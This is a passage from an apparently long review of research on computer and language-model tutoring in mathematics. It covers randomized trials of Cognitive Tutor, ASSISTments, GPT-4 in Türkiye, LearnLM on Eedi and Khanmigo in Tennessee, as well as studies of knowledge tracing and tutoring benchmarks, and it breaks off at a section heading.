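The most important of these large trials tested Cognitive Tutor Algebra I in 147 middle and high schools in seven states. John Pane and colleagues at the RAND Corporation paired similar schools and randomly assigned one in each pair to adopt the program for two years, while the other kept its existing algebra course. What Works Clearinghouse's *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at scale* (2016), a federal review of the high-school results, covers 5,738 students and gives the trial's design the highest rating.

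Students who used the program in its first year did no better than the comparison students, with an effect of -0.06 SD. In the second year, the effect was 0.20 SD in high schools and about the same in middle schools, though the middle school effect was not statistically significant. An effect of 0.20 SD is much smaller than Kulik and Fletcher's median of 0.66 SD, but it is large for a randomized trial in ordinary schools.

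The second-year students were mostly a new group taking algebra for the first time, so most had not used the program for two years. Their teachers, however, had more experience with it. Kulik and Fletcher describe an older study in which teachers' experience with the program seemed to matter a great deal. An experienced teacher's classes gained 0.96 SD from a geometry tutor, while the classes of two teachers who were new to it lost 0.23 SD. The new teachers graded papers while their students worked at the computers. The experienced teacher walked around the room, helped students who were stuck and gave the others harder questions. With only three teachers, the difference could have had many causes, but a program plausibly works better when the teacher uses the time it frees up to help students.

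It is also hard to say how much of the 0.20 SD came from the software. Cognitive Tutor was a curriculum with its own textbook and style of teaching. Students typically spent three periods a week in class and two in the computer lab. Teachers had several days of training, including one during the school year when trainers watched their lessons and, according to the What Works Clearinghouse, offered recommendations. The trial tested this whole package, so a school that bought only the software might get a different result.

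The same package can also lower scores. Pane's group had earlier tested Cognitive Tutor Geometry in eight high schools, and students who took it scored 0.19 SD lower than those in the district's usual course. The What Works Clearinghouse accepted the trial with reservations in *An Experiment to Evaluate the Efficacy of Cognitive Tutor Geometry* (2016). Many teachers had trouble with the curriculum's teaching style, which required them to lecture less and have students work things out together. Classroom observers found that they did this only slightly more than teachers in the comparison classes. The students may therefore have lost some of their usual lessons without getting much of the intended replacement.

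### The federal software trials

The US Department of Education also ran large randomized trials of commercial software, and published the results in 2007 and 2009. The products for grade 6 included Larson Pre-Algebra and Achieve Now. Those for algebra included Cognitive Tutor and Larson Algebra. The 2009 results came from a second group of students, whose teachers had already used the products for a year. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper calculated these effects, after adjusting for differences at the start:

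| Subject | 2007 results | 2009 results |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 6 mathematics | 0.14 SD (3,136 students) | -0.12 SD (659 students) |
| Algebra | -0.07 SD (1,404 students) | 0.09 SD (534 students) |

In algebra, the results improved when the teachers had more experience, as they did in the Cognitive Tutor trial, but in grade 6 the results got worse. The comparison between years is rough because the second-year groups were much smaller and some products had dropped out. Still, the grade 6 results suggest that a disappointing first year isn't always followed by a better second one.

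These trials are weak evidence about step-based tutoring, because Cognitive Tutor was the only product tested that Kulik and Fletcher accept as an ITS. Their figure for it is slightly negative. Students in that comparison used the tutor for an average of 2,149 minutes over 24 weeks, or about an hour and a half a week, so the poor result did not happen because students never logged in.

### ASSISTments

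The homework platform ASSISTments did better with a simpler design. Jeremy Roschelle and colleagues tested it in 43 schools in Maine, which gave every seventh-grader a laptop to take home. Teachers assigned homework through the program, often from their usual textbook. The program told students immediately whether an answer was right, offered hints on some problems, and showed teachers the next morning which problems had caused trouble. The comparison schools assigned homework as usual. At the end of the year, the 2,850 students took a standardized mathematics test, and those who had used ASSISTments scored 0.18 SD higher. Students who had started with low scores benefited most.

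This last result is encouraging, since Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper had found negative average effects for low achievers, though in only two or three studies.

Mingyu Feng and colleagues repeated the trial in North Carolina, where the pandemic interrupted it. Students who had used the program a year earlier had an advantage of about 0.10 SD on the state test at the end of grade 8, roughly half the effect in Maine. But this measures retention over a full year, which hardly any tutoring study has attempted, and a small effect that lasts could matter more than a large one that fades within two weeks.

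ASSISTments is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the interaction plateau. It gave feedback only on answers for much of the homework, yet its effect on a standardized test was about the same as Cognitive Tutor's in its second year. Perhaps feedback on steps matters less for short homework problems, where the answer is only a step or two away. Teachers may also have supplied the missing help. A teacher who knows that half the class got question 7 wrong can spend ten minutes taking the whole class through its steps, as a tutor's inner loop would for one student.

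### Moving on without mastery

Mastery learning accounted for most of Bloom's effect, and it was a central feature of Cognitive Tutor. Israni, Sales and Pane (2018), in *Mastery Learning in Practice*, used logs from the Algebra I trial to check how closely schools followed it. They found that students often moved on before showing mastery and often worked through units out of order.

Students were held to the mastery rule less strictly in the second year than in the first. If the rule had been the main source of the benefit, the effect should have been larger in the first year. But students learned more than the comparison group only in the second year.

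One possible reason is that strict mastery learning takes time, and schools have a fixed amount of it. Suppose a course has ten units and 30 weeks, and a slow student needs five weeks to master each unit. Under strict mastery learning, this student finishes six units. If they can then answer 90 percent of the questions on those six and none on the others, they will score 54 percent on a final exam that covers all ten equally. If the teacher instead moves the student on every three weeks, the student will get through all ten units, and will score 65 percent if they can answer that share of the questions on each.

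In this example, the tutor's objective is to secure each skill before the next one, while the teacher's is to cover the course before the exam. Which is better for the student depends on how much the later units build on the earlier ones. A student who can't distribute will struggle with quadratic equations, so the 65 percent might fall to 50 by the end of the year, in which case the strict rule would have been better. Burke's pupils faced less of this trade-off because corrections and retests came with extra teaching time.

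A second possibility is that skipping ahead was a mistake, and the second year went well anyway because teachers had improved in other ways. Israni and colleagues found some support for this. Students whose teachers moved them out of a section before they had mastered it tended to score lower on the final test than similar students who stayed. The comparison wasn't randomized, so the students who moved may have been struggling in ways the researchers couldn't measure, though only a fairly strong hidden difference could account for the result. The apparent harm also varied a lot between classrooms. Some teachers probably moved students on because they judged that more practice would be wasted, while others may only have wanted to keep the class together.

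## What do language-model tutors lose when they aim at correct answers?

The tutors in those trials came with prepared problems, a running estimate of what each student knew, and rules for using that estimate. A general-purpose chatbot has none of these. The student brings a problem, the model replies, and the next conversation may start with no record of the last. Rewarding the model for correct answers does little to make up for this, because a reply can be correct regardless of what the student knows.

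### Why correct answers favour telling

A model rewarded for its own correct solutions gets the same credit whether the reader could have written the solution or can't follow its first line. A developer could instead reward a tutor when the student reaches the right answer. Suppose a student has written 6x + 4 - 2 = 16. Pointing out the missing 12 leads to a right answer 95 percent of the time, while asking the student to try x = 2 does so 70 percent of the time. The tutor will learn to point out the 12, even if asking students to try x = 2 would leave more of them able to distribute the next day.

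Rewarding replies that people approve of doesn't solve the problem either. *MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models, which predict people's approval during training, can recognize good teaching. It used 482 examples in which an expert teacher had improved a novice's reply to a student. The novices tended to give away the answer, while the experts preferred hints and questions. Reward models that do well on ordinary chat picked the expert's reply only slightly more often than chance. A small model that the researchers trained on teaching examples picked it 84 percent of the time.

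In *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) classified 14,637 replies from GPT-4o-mini to 203 students in an introductory AI course at an American university. The model had no teaching instructions and was told only to be a helpful assistant. It gave a complete solution in 55 percent of replies, a detailed explanation in another 40 percent, and a hint in 43 replies, or 0.3 percent.

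The students were working on programming assignments and often asked for code, so some of the direct replies gave them what they asked for. But the replies to conceptual questions were nearly as direct. Once the researchers accounted for students' earlier results and the kinds of questions they asked, the amount of help a student received barely improved predictions of later exam scores. That isn't good evidence that the help was harmless, because nearly all the students got a lot of it.

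Developers can fairly easily make tutors reveal answers less often. In *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite each tutored a simulated student through 450 dialogues, using one of five teaching strategies. They revealed the answer in 8.9 and 7.1 percent of cases, respectively. But a tutor that withholds the answer can still lack information about what the student knows.

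### How help erases the evidence

Help also makes a right answer less informative. The distribution example from knowledge tracing illustrates this, though its numbers are invented and the calculation is not from a published study. In that example, a right answer from a student working alone raised the tutor's estimate from 0.3 to 0.66, because a student who didn't know the rule would guess right only 20 percent of the time.

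Now suppose the tutor's reply contains so much of the solution that a student without the rule gets the step right 90 percent of the time. A student who knows the rule also gets it right 90 percent of the time. The calculation becomes:

- P(L | right) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.27/0.90 = 0.3

The right answer leaves the estimate exactly where it was, and so does a wrong one (0.03/0.10). Smaller amounts of help destroy part of the evidence:

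| Chance of a right answer without the rule | Estimate after a right answer | Estimate after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (no help) | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The learning step then raises the estimate from 0.30 to 0.37, whatever the student wrote. If the tutor kept helping this much, the estimate would pass 0.95 after 26 problems, only because the formula assumes that every problem teaches something.

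A tutor that doesn't account for the help it gives makes a worse mistake. If it keeps the guess rate at 0.2, three right answers in a row raise its estimate of the probability that the student knows the rule to 0.98, and the student moves on. With the correct guess rate, the estimate would be 0.49, or lower if copying a step teaches less than working it out. Every student has a 73 percent chance of getting those three answers right, whether or not they know the rule.

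Older tutors mostly avoid this problem by counting only the first attempt at a step and scoring a request for help as wrong. A chat has no clear first attempt. A student may ask three questions before writing anything down, and each reply reveals a different amount of the answer. The guess rate should therefore change from one message to the next, but knowledge-tracing models typically don't receive the tutor's messages. *StudentSim* (2026) identifies only one variant that does, knowledge tracing from dialogue.

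Most language-model tutors have no explicit model of the student, though those that have one usually use it. Adak and colleagues coded 88 studies of such tutors and found an explicit teaching policy in 62, but an explicit student model in only 20. Fourteen of those 20 used the model to choose a later action. Nine studies had all of these parts and also measured some outcome for the learner or the task.

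### Solving a problem and teaching it

Macina and colleagues compared how well eight models solve mathematics problems with how well they teach mathematics. They tested solving with school word problems. To test teaching, they had each model reply to a student's mistake, and used a reward model they had trained to compare the reply with a human teacher's. They repeated the teaching test with detailed instructions, such as to ask guiding questions, and with longer conversations.

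| Model | Problems solved | Reply beats the teacher's | With teaching instructions | In longer conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% | 64% | 63% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 61% | 67% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 63% | 70% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 50% | 82% | 46% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 94% | 64% | 68% | 66% |
| ScienceTutor 7B | 62% | 37% | 48% | 38% |
| SocraticLM 7B | 73% | 39% | 39% | 28% |
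| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 88% | 6% | 7% | 5% |

The researchers describe a trade-off between solving and teaching. The best evidence is Qwen2.5-Math, a model specialized in mathematical reasoning, which solved 88 percent of the problems but almost never wrote the better reply. SocraticLM, a version of the same model retrained for tutoring, taught better but solved fewer problems.

The other models fit a trade-off less well. LearnLM, which Google trained for education, had the highest solving score and tied for the highest teaching score. GPT-4o improved from 50 to 82 percent when given teaching instructions, so its first score reflected its default behavior more than its ability. The table supports a weaker claim, that skill at solving doesn't by itself produce good teaching. Nor does it produce skill at finding mistakes, since GPT-4o scored only 0.37 out of 1 on locating a student's first wrong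 step.

These scores also depend on the reward model's training examples, which favoured questions and hints over replies that gave away the solution. A tutor may therefore lose points for explaining a rule to a student who needs the explanation. The scores describe the form of a reply, and nobody tested whether students learned from it.

Researchers have found the same gap in newer models. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver to Tutor*, report that leading models do very well on tasks with checkable solutions but struggle to apply teaching principles. *MMTutorBench* (2025) gave GPT-5 a score of 0.72 for insight into the problem and 0.30 for adapting to the student's level. Between the second and third turns of a conversation, GPT-5's insight score rose from 0.87 to 0.91, while its score for not revealing too much of the solution fell from 0.18 to 0.09.

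### Does the reply depend on the student?

A benchmark like this scores hints, corrections and other moves separately. In *The learner who does not learn*, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) point out that a model can make each move correctly without ever adapting to the learner.

Borchers and Shou (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, tested adaptation by removing information. They took 75 scenarios from Lynnette, an equation-solving tutor, recorded while ten children worked on problems with a parent's help. The language model's job was to suggest messages that the parent could send. Its prompt contained the equation, any chat so far and five kinds of information from the tutor:

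- the student's correct steps
- the student's incorrect steps
- the next step the tutor suggested
- the knowledge components involved
- any hints the student had seen

The researchers ran each scenario once in full, then five more times with a different item left out each time. Three models (Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o) produced 1,350 replies in total. A separate program converted each reply into a list of 3,072 numbers representing its meaning, so the researchers could measure how much the replies changed when an item was missing.

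Only one of the 15 comparisons showed a reliable change. Llama 3 70B's replies changed when the prompt left out the student's errors (p = .035). Removing the knowledge components or the hints made no detectable difference to any model.

Borchers and Shou conclude that tutoring based on such models is unlikely to match the benefits of an ITS. But their test required a very large change in the replies. Removing one item had to change a reply more than two randomly paired replies typically differed, and most of those pairs came from different scenarios. A tutor could switch from a hint to an open question about the same equation and still fail. The items also overlap, so a model that has the equation and the suggested next step can probably infer the knowledge component without its name. The experiment therefore shows that the replies didn't change drastically, but not that the models ignored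 the student.

Another problem is that a high quality rating is not always evidence that a tutor adapted to the student. A program trained to recognize good tutoring approved 68 percent of Llama 3 8B's responses to errors, compared with 47 percent for Llama 3 70B and 55 percent for GPT-4o. The small model sometimes produced garbled text, but often it just asked what the student was thinking. When one child asked about dividing both sides of 2x + 1 = 5x + 10 by 2 or 5, Llama 3 8B suggested asking for the child's plan so far. That is sensible, but it would suit almost any student with almost any equation.

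In *Can Vision Language Models Be Adaptive in Mathematics Education?*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with GPT-5, o1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.2 11B. They invented six learners with different test scores, attitudes and confidence, and varied how much of this information the models received. Trained raters scored 600 replies on whether they suited the learner. The models did worst when they had little information, which suggests that newer models do use what they are given.

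The scores were about the same for strong, average and weak learners. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign of one-size-fits-all teaching, but the raters scored how well each reply suited its learner, so a tutor that adapted equally well to everyone would also get equal scores. Either way, GPT-5 has plenty of room to improve, since it satisfied between 51 and 64 percent of the criteria.

### Predicting answers from past answers

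To fit its replies to what a student knows, a tutor needs an estimate of that knowledge. *Problems with Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could provide this estimate in place of deep knowledge tracing. Both kinds of model used a student's earlier answers to predict whether the next one would be right. The data were about 450,000 answers by 8,000 students on the ASSISTments platform.

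| Model | AUC | Predictions correct | Updates in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep knowledge tracing | 0.83 | 75% | 41% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | 64% | 50% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on these records | 0.77 | 72% | 45% |

Always predicting that the student would answer correctly would have been right 59 percent of the time, so the untrained Llama model added little. Training it helped but took 198 hours on two high-end processors, while training a deep knowledge tracing model took 51 seconds on one modest processor.

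An update goes in the wrong direction when, for example, the estimate for a skill falls after a right answer. When one student correctly answered three questions in a row on multiplying and dividing integers, the trained Llama model's estimate dropped to 50 percent after the second and rose to 85 percent after the third. A tutor acting on such estimates might send the student back to an easier topic halfway through. Deep knowledge tracing was only somewhat better, moving in the wrong direction 41 percent of the time. Some of these updates may be reasonable, since the learning step in BKT can raise a very low estimate after an error.

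The comparison tested one small model from 2024 under unfavourable conditions. The prompt contained each quiz's number, the name of the skill and whether the student answered correctly, but not the question or the student's answer. Hooshyar and colleagues acknowledge that in another group's experiments, where the prompts included much more text, GPT-4 and GLM-4 matched deep models at predicting the next answer.

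But larger models haven't done well without training. In *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 3.3 70B and two versions of Qwen3-Next 80B predicted 52 to 56 percent of answers correctly, when always predicting "right" would have scored 51 percent. *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (2026) also finds that specialized knowledge-tracing models outperform language models. There seems to be little reason to use a language model to turn a long list of right and wrong answers into a probability.

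### What conversation adds

The case for language models is much stronger when the evidence is in words. Suppose a tutor asks what the 3 multiplies in 3(2x + 4), and the student replies, "Just the 2x, because they're next to each other." BKT can record this only as a wrong answer. A language model can identify the belief behind it and reply without a prewritten hint. Borchers and Shou cite an experiment by Zachary Pardos and Shreya Bhandari in which ChatGPT's help with mathematics produced learning gains similar to those from help written by human tutors.

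Knowledge tracing from dialogue is an attempt to estimate what students know from such conversations. Alexander Scarlatos, Ryan Baker and Andrew Lan use a language model to label the knowledge components in each exchange and mark whether the student's reply is right. A specialized model then traces the student's knowledge. Later work from Lan's group also accounts for the student's ability and the difficulty of the tutor's question.

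The labels matter because correct replies can be evidence about different skills. If the tutor asks what the 3 multiplies, the answer "everything in the brackets" is evidence about distribution. If the tutor has already explained that and asks for 3 times 4, the answer "12" is evidence only about multiplication. A program that reads both sides of the conversation can tell these cases apart, and could in principle adjust the guess rate to account for what the tutor had just revealed.

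Such an estimate is hard to check directly. *Conversational Learning Diagnosis via Reasoning Multi-Turn Interactive Learning* (Yao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks its estimate through prediction. It updates the estimate at every turn, predicts the student's future responses from it, and uses the result to revise its reasoning. This is a sensible test, but if the tutor is still helping, it tests predictions of assisted performance. A system could pass by learning that students usually get the next line right after a strong hint.

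### A long context as the student model

Current language models can process very long inputs, so a developer might skip the separate estimate and put the student's whole history into the context, the text that the model receives with each request. The model would then have all the evidence, including details that would be lost in a probability, such as whether the student or the tutor first mentioned the 12.

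In *RegulaTutor*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) tested recent models this way on 1,000 cases, each with a history of 199 learning records. The models had to answer factual questions about the history and diagnose the learner's difficulty, and the researchers compared their answers with reference answers. The researchers then added software that searched the records, summarized the evidence and suggested how to teach the student.

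| Model | Facts from the history | Diagnosis | Diagnosis with the added software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 42% | 48% | 49% |
| Gemini-3.7-flash | 57% | 46% | 38% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 55% | 38% | 41% |
| Kimi-k3 | 47% | 26% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-flash | 56% | 29% | 42% |

Even with the whole history, none of these models diagnosed half of the cases correctly on its own. The added software helped Gemini find the right records, raising its score on factual questions from 57 to 76 percent, but its diagnoses got worse. With the same software, a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, raised its diagnosis score from 30 to 51 percent, higher than any of the larger models reached. The test used fixed histories and no live students, so it can't show how much the wrong diagnoses would have affected learning.

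More context isn't always better. *ConceptKT* (2026) finds that language models predict students' answers better when the prompt contains past responses selected for similar concepts and meaning. In *AdaTutor* (2026), a tutor trained with the full dialogue reached a final accuracy of 73 percent on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, versus 51 percent for one trained without it. On science questions, the tutor trained without the dialogue did slightly better, with 67 percent versus 64.

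For now, a long context seems to be a good record of what happened but an unreliable basis for estimating what the student knows. BKT gives the same estimate every time it processes the same answers, and researchers can compare that estimate with later tests. A language model has to make a new estimate with each request. These estimates could become more reliable as models improve. A model that can run programs could also apply the knowledge-tracing formula to the student's history, but it would then be using a separate student model.

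### Joining a student model to a language model

Hooshyar and colleagues recommend keeping the estimate outside the language model and retrieving it before each reply. For the student with the brackets, the tutor might retrieve estimates of 0.15 for distribution and 0.92 for collecting like terms. The language model could then explain distribution and leave the student to collect the terms without help.

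Putting these numbers in the prompt may not be enough, because the model may not use them. It seems safer to have an ordinary program use the estimate to choose between a worked example, a hint and a new problem, and then have the language model write the text. A developer could test that program separately by changing the estimate and checking that the choice changes.

Some recent systems rebuild parts of the older tutors in this way. Adak and colleagues describe CogGen, which combines BKT with cognitive apprenticeship, a method in which the teacher demonstrates a skill and gradually hands the work over to the student. *Planning-Guided Tutoring with Assessment-Driven Memory for Pedagogical LLM Tutors* (2026) presents ScaffoldLM, which turns a problem's solution into a teaching plan. At each step it infers what the student understands, checks whether the student has reached the step's goal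 and chooses the next action. This closely resembles VanLehn's inner loop, except that nobody has to write the steps in advance. ScaffoldLM scored well on benchmarks of tutoring quality, but these don't measure what students learn.

*Large Language Models and Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Mishra, 2026) proposes a looser combination. An ITS would teach material that students need to master precisely, and a language model would help them explore open questions, where getting a different answer each time is useful. For example, the ITS could teach why the sky is blue, and the language model could discuss why blues music is popular. This division would avoid many errors but give up the language model's ability to understand a student's explanation of an algebra mistake.

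The outer loop has received less attention, perhaps because chatbot users usually bring their own problems. *LearnerCoMPASS* (2026) uses a separate diagnosis model to estimate what a student knows and plan a path through the material, and a network of facts and concepts to limit what the language model can make up. In the researchers' tests, it produced better learning paths than rival systems. But better estimates or paths may not lead to more learning, as Lyu's group found when their redesigned mathematics tutor did no better than the old one.

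Angel Chung and colleagues tested a language-model tutor paired with a program that adjusted the difficulty of the next practice problem based on how the student had been working. According to Adak and colleagues, high school students used the system for five months, and those given an adaptive sequence of problems did better on an unassisted final exam than those given a fixed sequence.

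## Do students learn more with language-model tutors?

Chung's trial compared two ways of choosing problems for the same tutor, so it can't show whether students learn more with a language-model tutor than without one. Experiments that can show this have found effects ranging from a gain of about 1 SD to a loss of more than a third of an SD. Much of this variation comes from what the comparison students were doing, what the test covered, and whether students given a tutor used it.

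### GPT-4 in Turkish mathematics classes

Most later work responds to an experiment that Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published in 2025, with nearly a thousand high school students in Türkiye. The students practised mathematics problems in class and then took a closed-book exam, without AI, on the same material. During practice, some had only their textbook and notes. Others had GPT-4 in a chat window much like ordinary ChatGPT. The rest had a version of GPT-4 that had guidance from teachers and was instructed to give hints instead of answers.

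| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted GPT-4 | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Hint-giving GPT-4 | 127% higher | About the same |

The percentages are relative to the average score of students without AI. If those students had averaged 60 points on the exam, students with unrestricted GPT-4 would have averaged about 50.

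Practice scores were higher with either version of GPT-4 than with the textbook, but exam scores were not. Copying would explain why unrestricted access lowered exam scores, but it's less obvious why the hints didn't raise them. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, suggest that students may have lost interest once they realized the tutor wouldn't give them the answer. The hints may also have given away too much of the solution. Practice scores more than doubled with the hints while exam scores didn't improve, which resembles the distribution example, where the right answers were weak evidence of what the student could do because the tutor had supplied most of the solution.

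Later experiments have not always favoured holding back. Walker, Fesler and colleagues, in a Stanford University review from November 2026, describe one by Cao and colleagues with 199 American college students. After each task, GPT-5 either gave the correct answer and an explanation at once, or began with encouragement and hints and gave the answer later. The students who got the answer at once scored higher on the final test. (In the fencing experiment, questions had done better than explanations.)

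In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) had 334 university students prepare for an exam with rewards for good results. Some had only a text from a textbook. Others also had an AI tutor, either from the start or only after reading alone. The students with a tutor scored 0.23 SD higher, and those who had it from the start did better than those who had to wait.

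These results may be compatible. Cao's students saw the answer to a task they had already attempted, so it worked as a correction. A student in Türkiye could ask for the solution before trying the problem. Fischer's students were studying a text, and asking a tutor what a paragraph means doesn't replace reading it the way getting a solution replaces solving a problem. But no experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so this is only a guess about why unrestricted access helped in one study and did harm in another.

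### Two physics lessons at Harvard

*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest benefit. The study randomly assigned which of two lessons each of 194 students in a physics course for life sciences majors took in class and which they took at home with an AI tutor. The class was a harder standard to beat than a lecture because it used active learning, in which students work through problems in groups with an instructor's help.

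On a test taken without the tutor right after the lesson, students had gained about twice as much from the AI lesson as from the class. The estimated advantage was between 0.73 and 1.3 standard deviations, depending on the method of analysis. The median student spent 49 minutes with the tutor, compared with 60 minutes in class.

According to the Harvard Gazette (2024), the researchers drew on their own teaching experience to write instructions for the tutor to follow in each lesson. Students at home also worked alone and at their own pace. The experiment can't separate the effect of the conversation from those of good preparation and self-pacing, because it had no group that worked through the same material at home without a chatbot. In earlier physics experiments, students who read the same material without a tutor did almost as well as students who talked with one.

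The test also covered only one lesson and came right after it, and every student did the lesson. The sessions at home were scheduled and proctored over Zoom, as KQED points out. It isn't clear that even Harvard students would use the tutor regularly on their own.

### LearnLM with a human editor

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial on Eedi, a mathematics platform that many British secondary schools use in lessons. The trial took place in May and June 2025 with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five schools. When a student got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform offered help. Some students always got a hint that Eedi had written in advance for that mistake. The others got a chat session, and the platform chose at random whether a human tutor or LearnLM led it. A human tutor read every message LearnLM drafted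 and could change or replace it before the student saw it.

After receiving help, students tried the same question again. The researchers looked at the first question on the next topic, which students answered before receiving any help on that topic.

| Help after a mistake | Right on the second try | Right on the first question of the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared hint | 65% | 56% |
| Human tutor | 91% | 61% |
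| LearnLM with a human editor | 93% | 66% |

Students who talked with human tutors scored 26 percentage points higher on their second try than students given prepared hints, but less than 5 points higher on the next topic. Most of the immediate gain from conversation did not carry over to a new question.

LearnLM's advantage over the human tutors on the next topic was 5.5 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from -1.4 to 12.4. The researchers put the probability that LearnLM really did better at 94 percent. These sessions seem to have been about as good as a human tutor's, and perhaps better.

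But the trial didn't test LearnLM alone. The human tutors changed about a quarter of its messages. They found only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts, and most often edited for pace. LearnLM kept asking questions after students had lost patience, or tried to discuss the reasoning of a student who had already understood and wanted to move on. Without an editor, some of those students might have given up. The model also had a prepared explanation of the misconception behind each wrong answer, so it didn't need to diagnose the misconception itself.

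### Khanmigo in Tennessee

The trials at Harvard and on Eedi measured the effects of using a tutor, while *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) measured the effects of schools making one available for two years. That tutor, Khanmigo, asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. It is part of Khan Academy, a website with lessons and exercises.

The trial took place in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, which already gave students who were behind in mathematics a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other grades continued with teacher-led work, worksheets and, in 14 of the schools, other practice software without an AI tutor.

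Students took a standardized mathematics test called MAP three times a year. Across two years, students in the Khanmigo grades gained about 0.06 SD more per school year than the others, a difference that is only borderline significant. The difference was 0.02 SD in the first year, which could easily be chance, and 0.08 SD in the second. ASSISTments had raised scores by 0.18 SD in Maine without a language model.

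Khan Academy's founder, Khan, emphasizes a larger number, 0.14 SD, in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. This is the estimated effect of taking part for the whole second year. Students left the remedial sessions as they improved, so on average only 61 percent of those in the Khanmigo grades were still attending. Dividing the second-year effect by that share gives 0.14. This is a reasonable estimate for the students who stayed, but it is too high if those who left kept some of what they had learned.

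Both numbers include the effect of Khan Academy's exercises, which the students got along with Khanmigo. Another study estimated that an hour of Khan Academy practice without AI raises MAP scores by 0.0047 SD on average, and by 0.0086 SD in the classrooms that used it best. Students in the Khanmigo grades practised for about 10.8 hours in the second year. At those rates, practice alone would raise scores by 0.05 to 0.09 SD. The measured effect was 0.08 SD, which leaves little of it to attribute to the tutor. The comparison isn't exact, since these were struggling students, who tend to gain less from each hour.

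Even the small effect may be an overestimate. Khan Academy uses students' MAP scores to choose their exercises, so the practice may suit that test particularly well. Oreopoulos and Low plan to add results from Tennessee's state test, which Khan Academy doesn't use to choose exercises.

### One mistake in six

The message logs from the second year suggest why Khanmigo made so little difference. Almost every student tried it, and 96 percent sent at least one message. But of the exercise sessions that included a mistake, the median student sent Khanmigo a message in just 17 percent. When students did write, this is what they sent:

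- Short answers to Khanmigo's questions, with no explanation: 39 percent
- Clicks on suggested prompts: 24 percent
- A mathematical question or a step of reasoning: 15 percent
- "idk", requests for the answer and the like: 13 percent
- Anything else, such as a request for an essay on the history of pizza: 9 percent

The short answers aren't necessarily a bad sign, since a question like "What number is it pointing to?" only calls for a number. But few students told the tutor what they didn't understand, and without that information a language model loses its main advantage over a program that only marks answers.

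Students avoided Khanmigo even though it was a click away during supervised lessons. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open by itself, but Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often students used it.

Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) covers a study by Robinson and colleagues of an AI literacy tutor in two high-poverty school districts. The schools expected two 30-minute sessions a week, but students averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other, according to LA School Report. Students used the program more when the researchers assigned human tutors to encourage them, but their reading scores did not improve. Robinson does not conclude that AI tutoring fails, since the students never used the program enough to find out.

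More students used Goblins, a mathematics website with an AI tutor that can speak and draw on a whiteboard. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes its use by 6,000 middle school students in Deer Valley, Arizona. Half of them solved at least two problems a week, and these students scored 0.11 SD higher on the year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. This was not a randomized trial, so the more frequent users may just have been more willing to practise mathematics. Teachers chose and assigned the problems, which probably increased use, though only 6 percent of students used Goblins for half an hour a week.

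### The same program with and without AI

If low use were the only problem, a tutor that students do use should produce a clear gain. Oreopoulos and his colleagues tested something close to this in the same Tennessee district in March 2026. More than 6,000 students spent one class period on NUMI, a practice program with short videos, exercises and worked solutions. Half of them also had an AI tutor beside each exercise, which avoided giving answers and repeatedly prompted students to use it. The program randomly assigned the AI tutor to individual students, so the comparison group, unusually, used the same program without the tutor.

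The researchers also varied the rule for moving on. Half the students needed three right answers in a row, while the others could move on after trying one question. About a week later, all of them took a short test in class.

Students with the AI worked more slowly and finished about one question fewer in the first exercise, but they were more likely to correct a mistake on the next attempt. On the test, the clearest benefit was among students who had to get three answers right in a row. In that group, those with the AI did about 3 percentage points better on the question that matched their first exercise, but no better on the comparable question from a topic they had not practised. Oreopoulos and colleagues call the gain marginally significant, and it is the most favourable of several comparisons.

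A gain of 3 points is small, but the researchers estimated that the practice itself helped by about the same amount. Students can't learn much in one class period with any program. The AI may have roughly doubled the small benefit of practice, or it may have had no effect.

The three-in-a-row rule raised the share of students who reached three right answers in a row by 29 percentage points, but on its own it did not clearly improve scores a week later. Using three in a row to measure success could therefore have made the tutor look much more effective than the later scores showed.

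Oreopoulos and colleagues argue that the rule and the AI work best together, because a student who must get the next three questions right has a reason to understand an explanation. This makes sense and fits the pattern in the results, but confirming it would require a longer trial, preferably with more than one question about each exercise.

### An assistant for Maryland students

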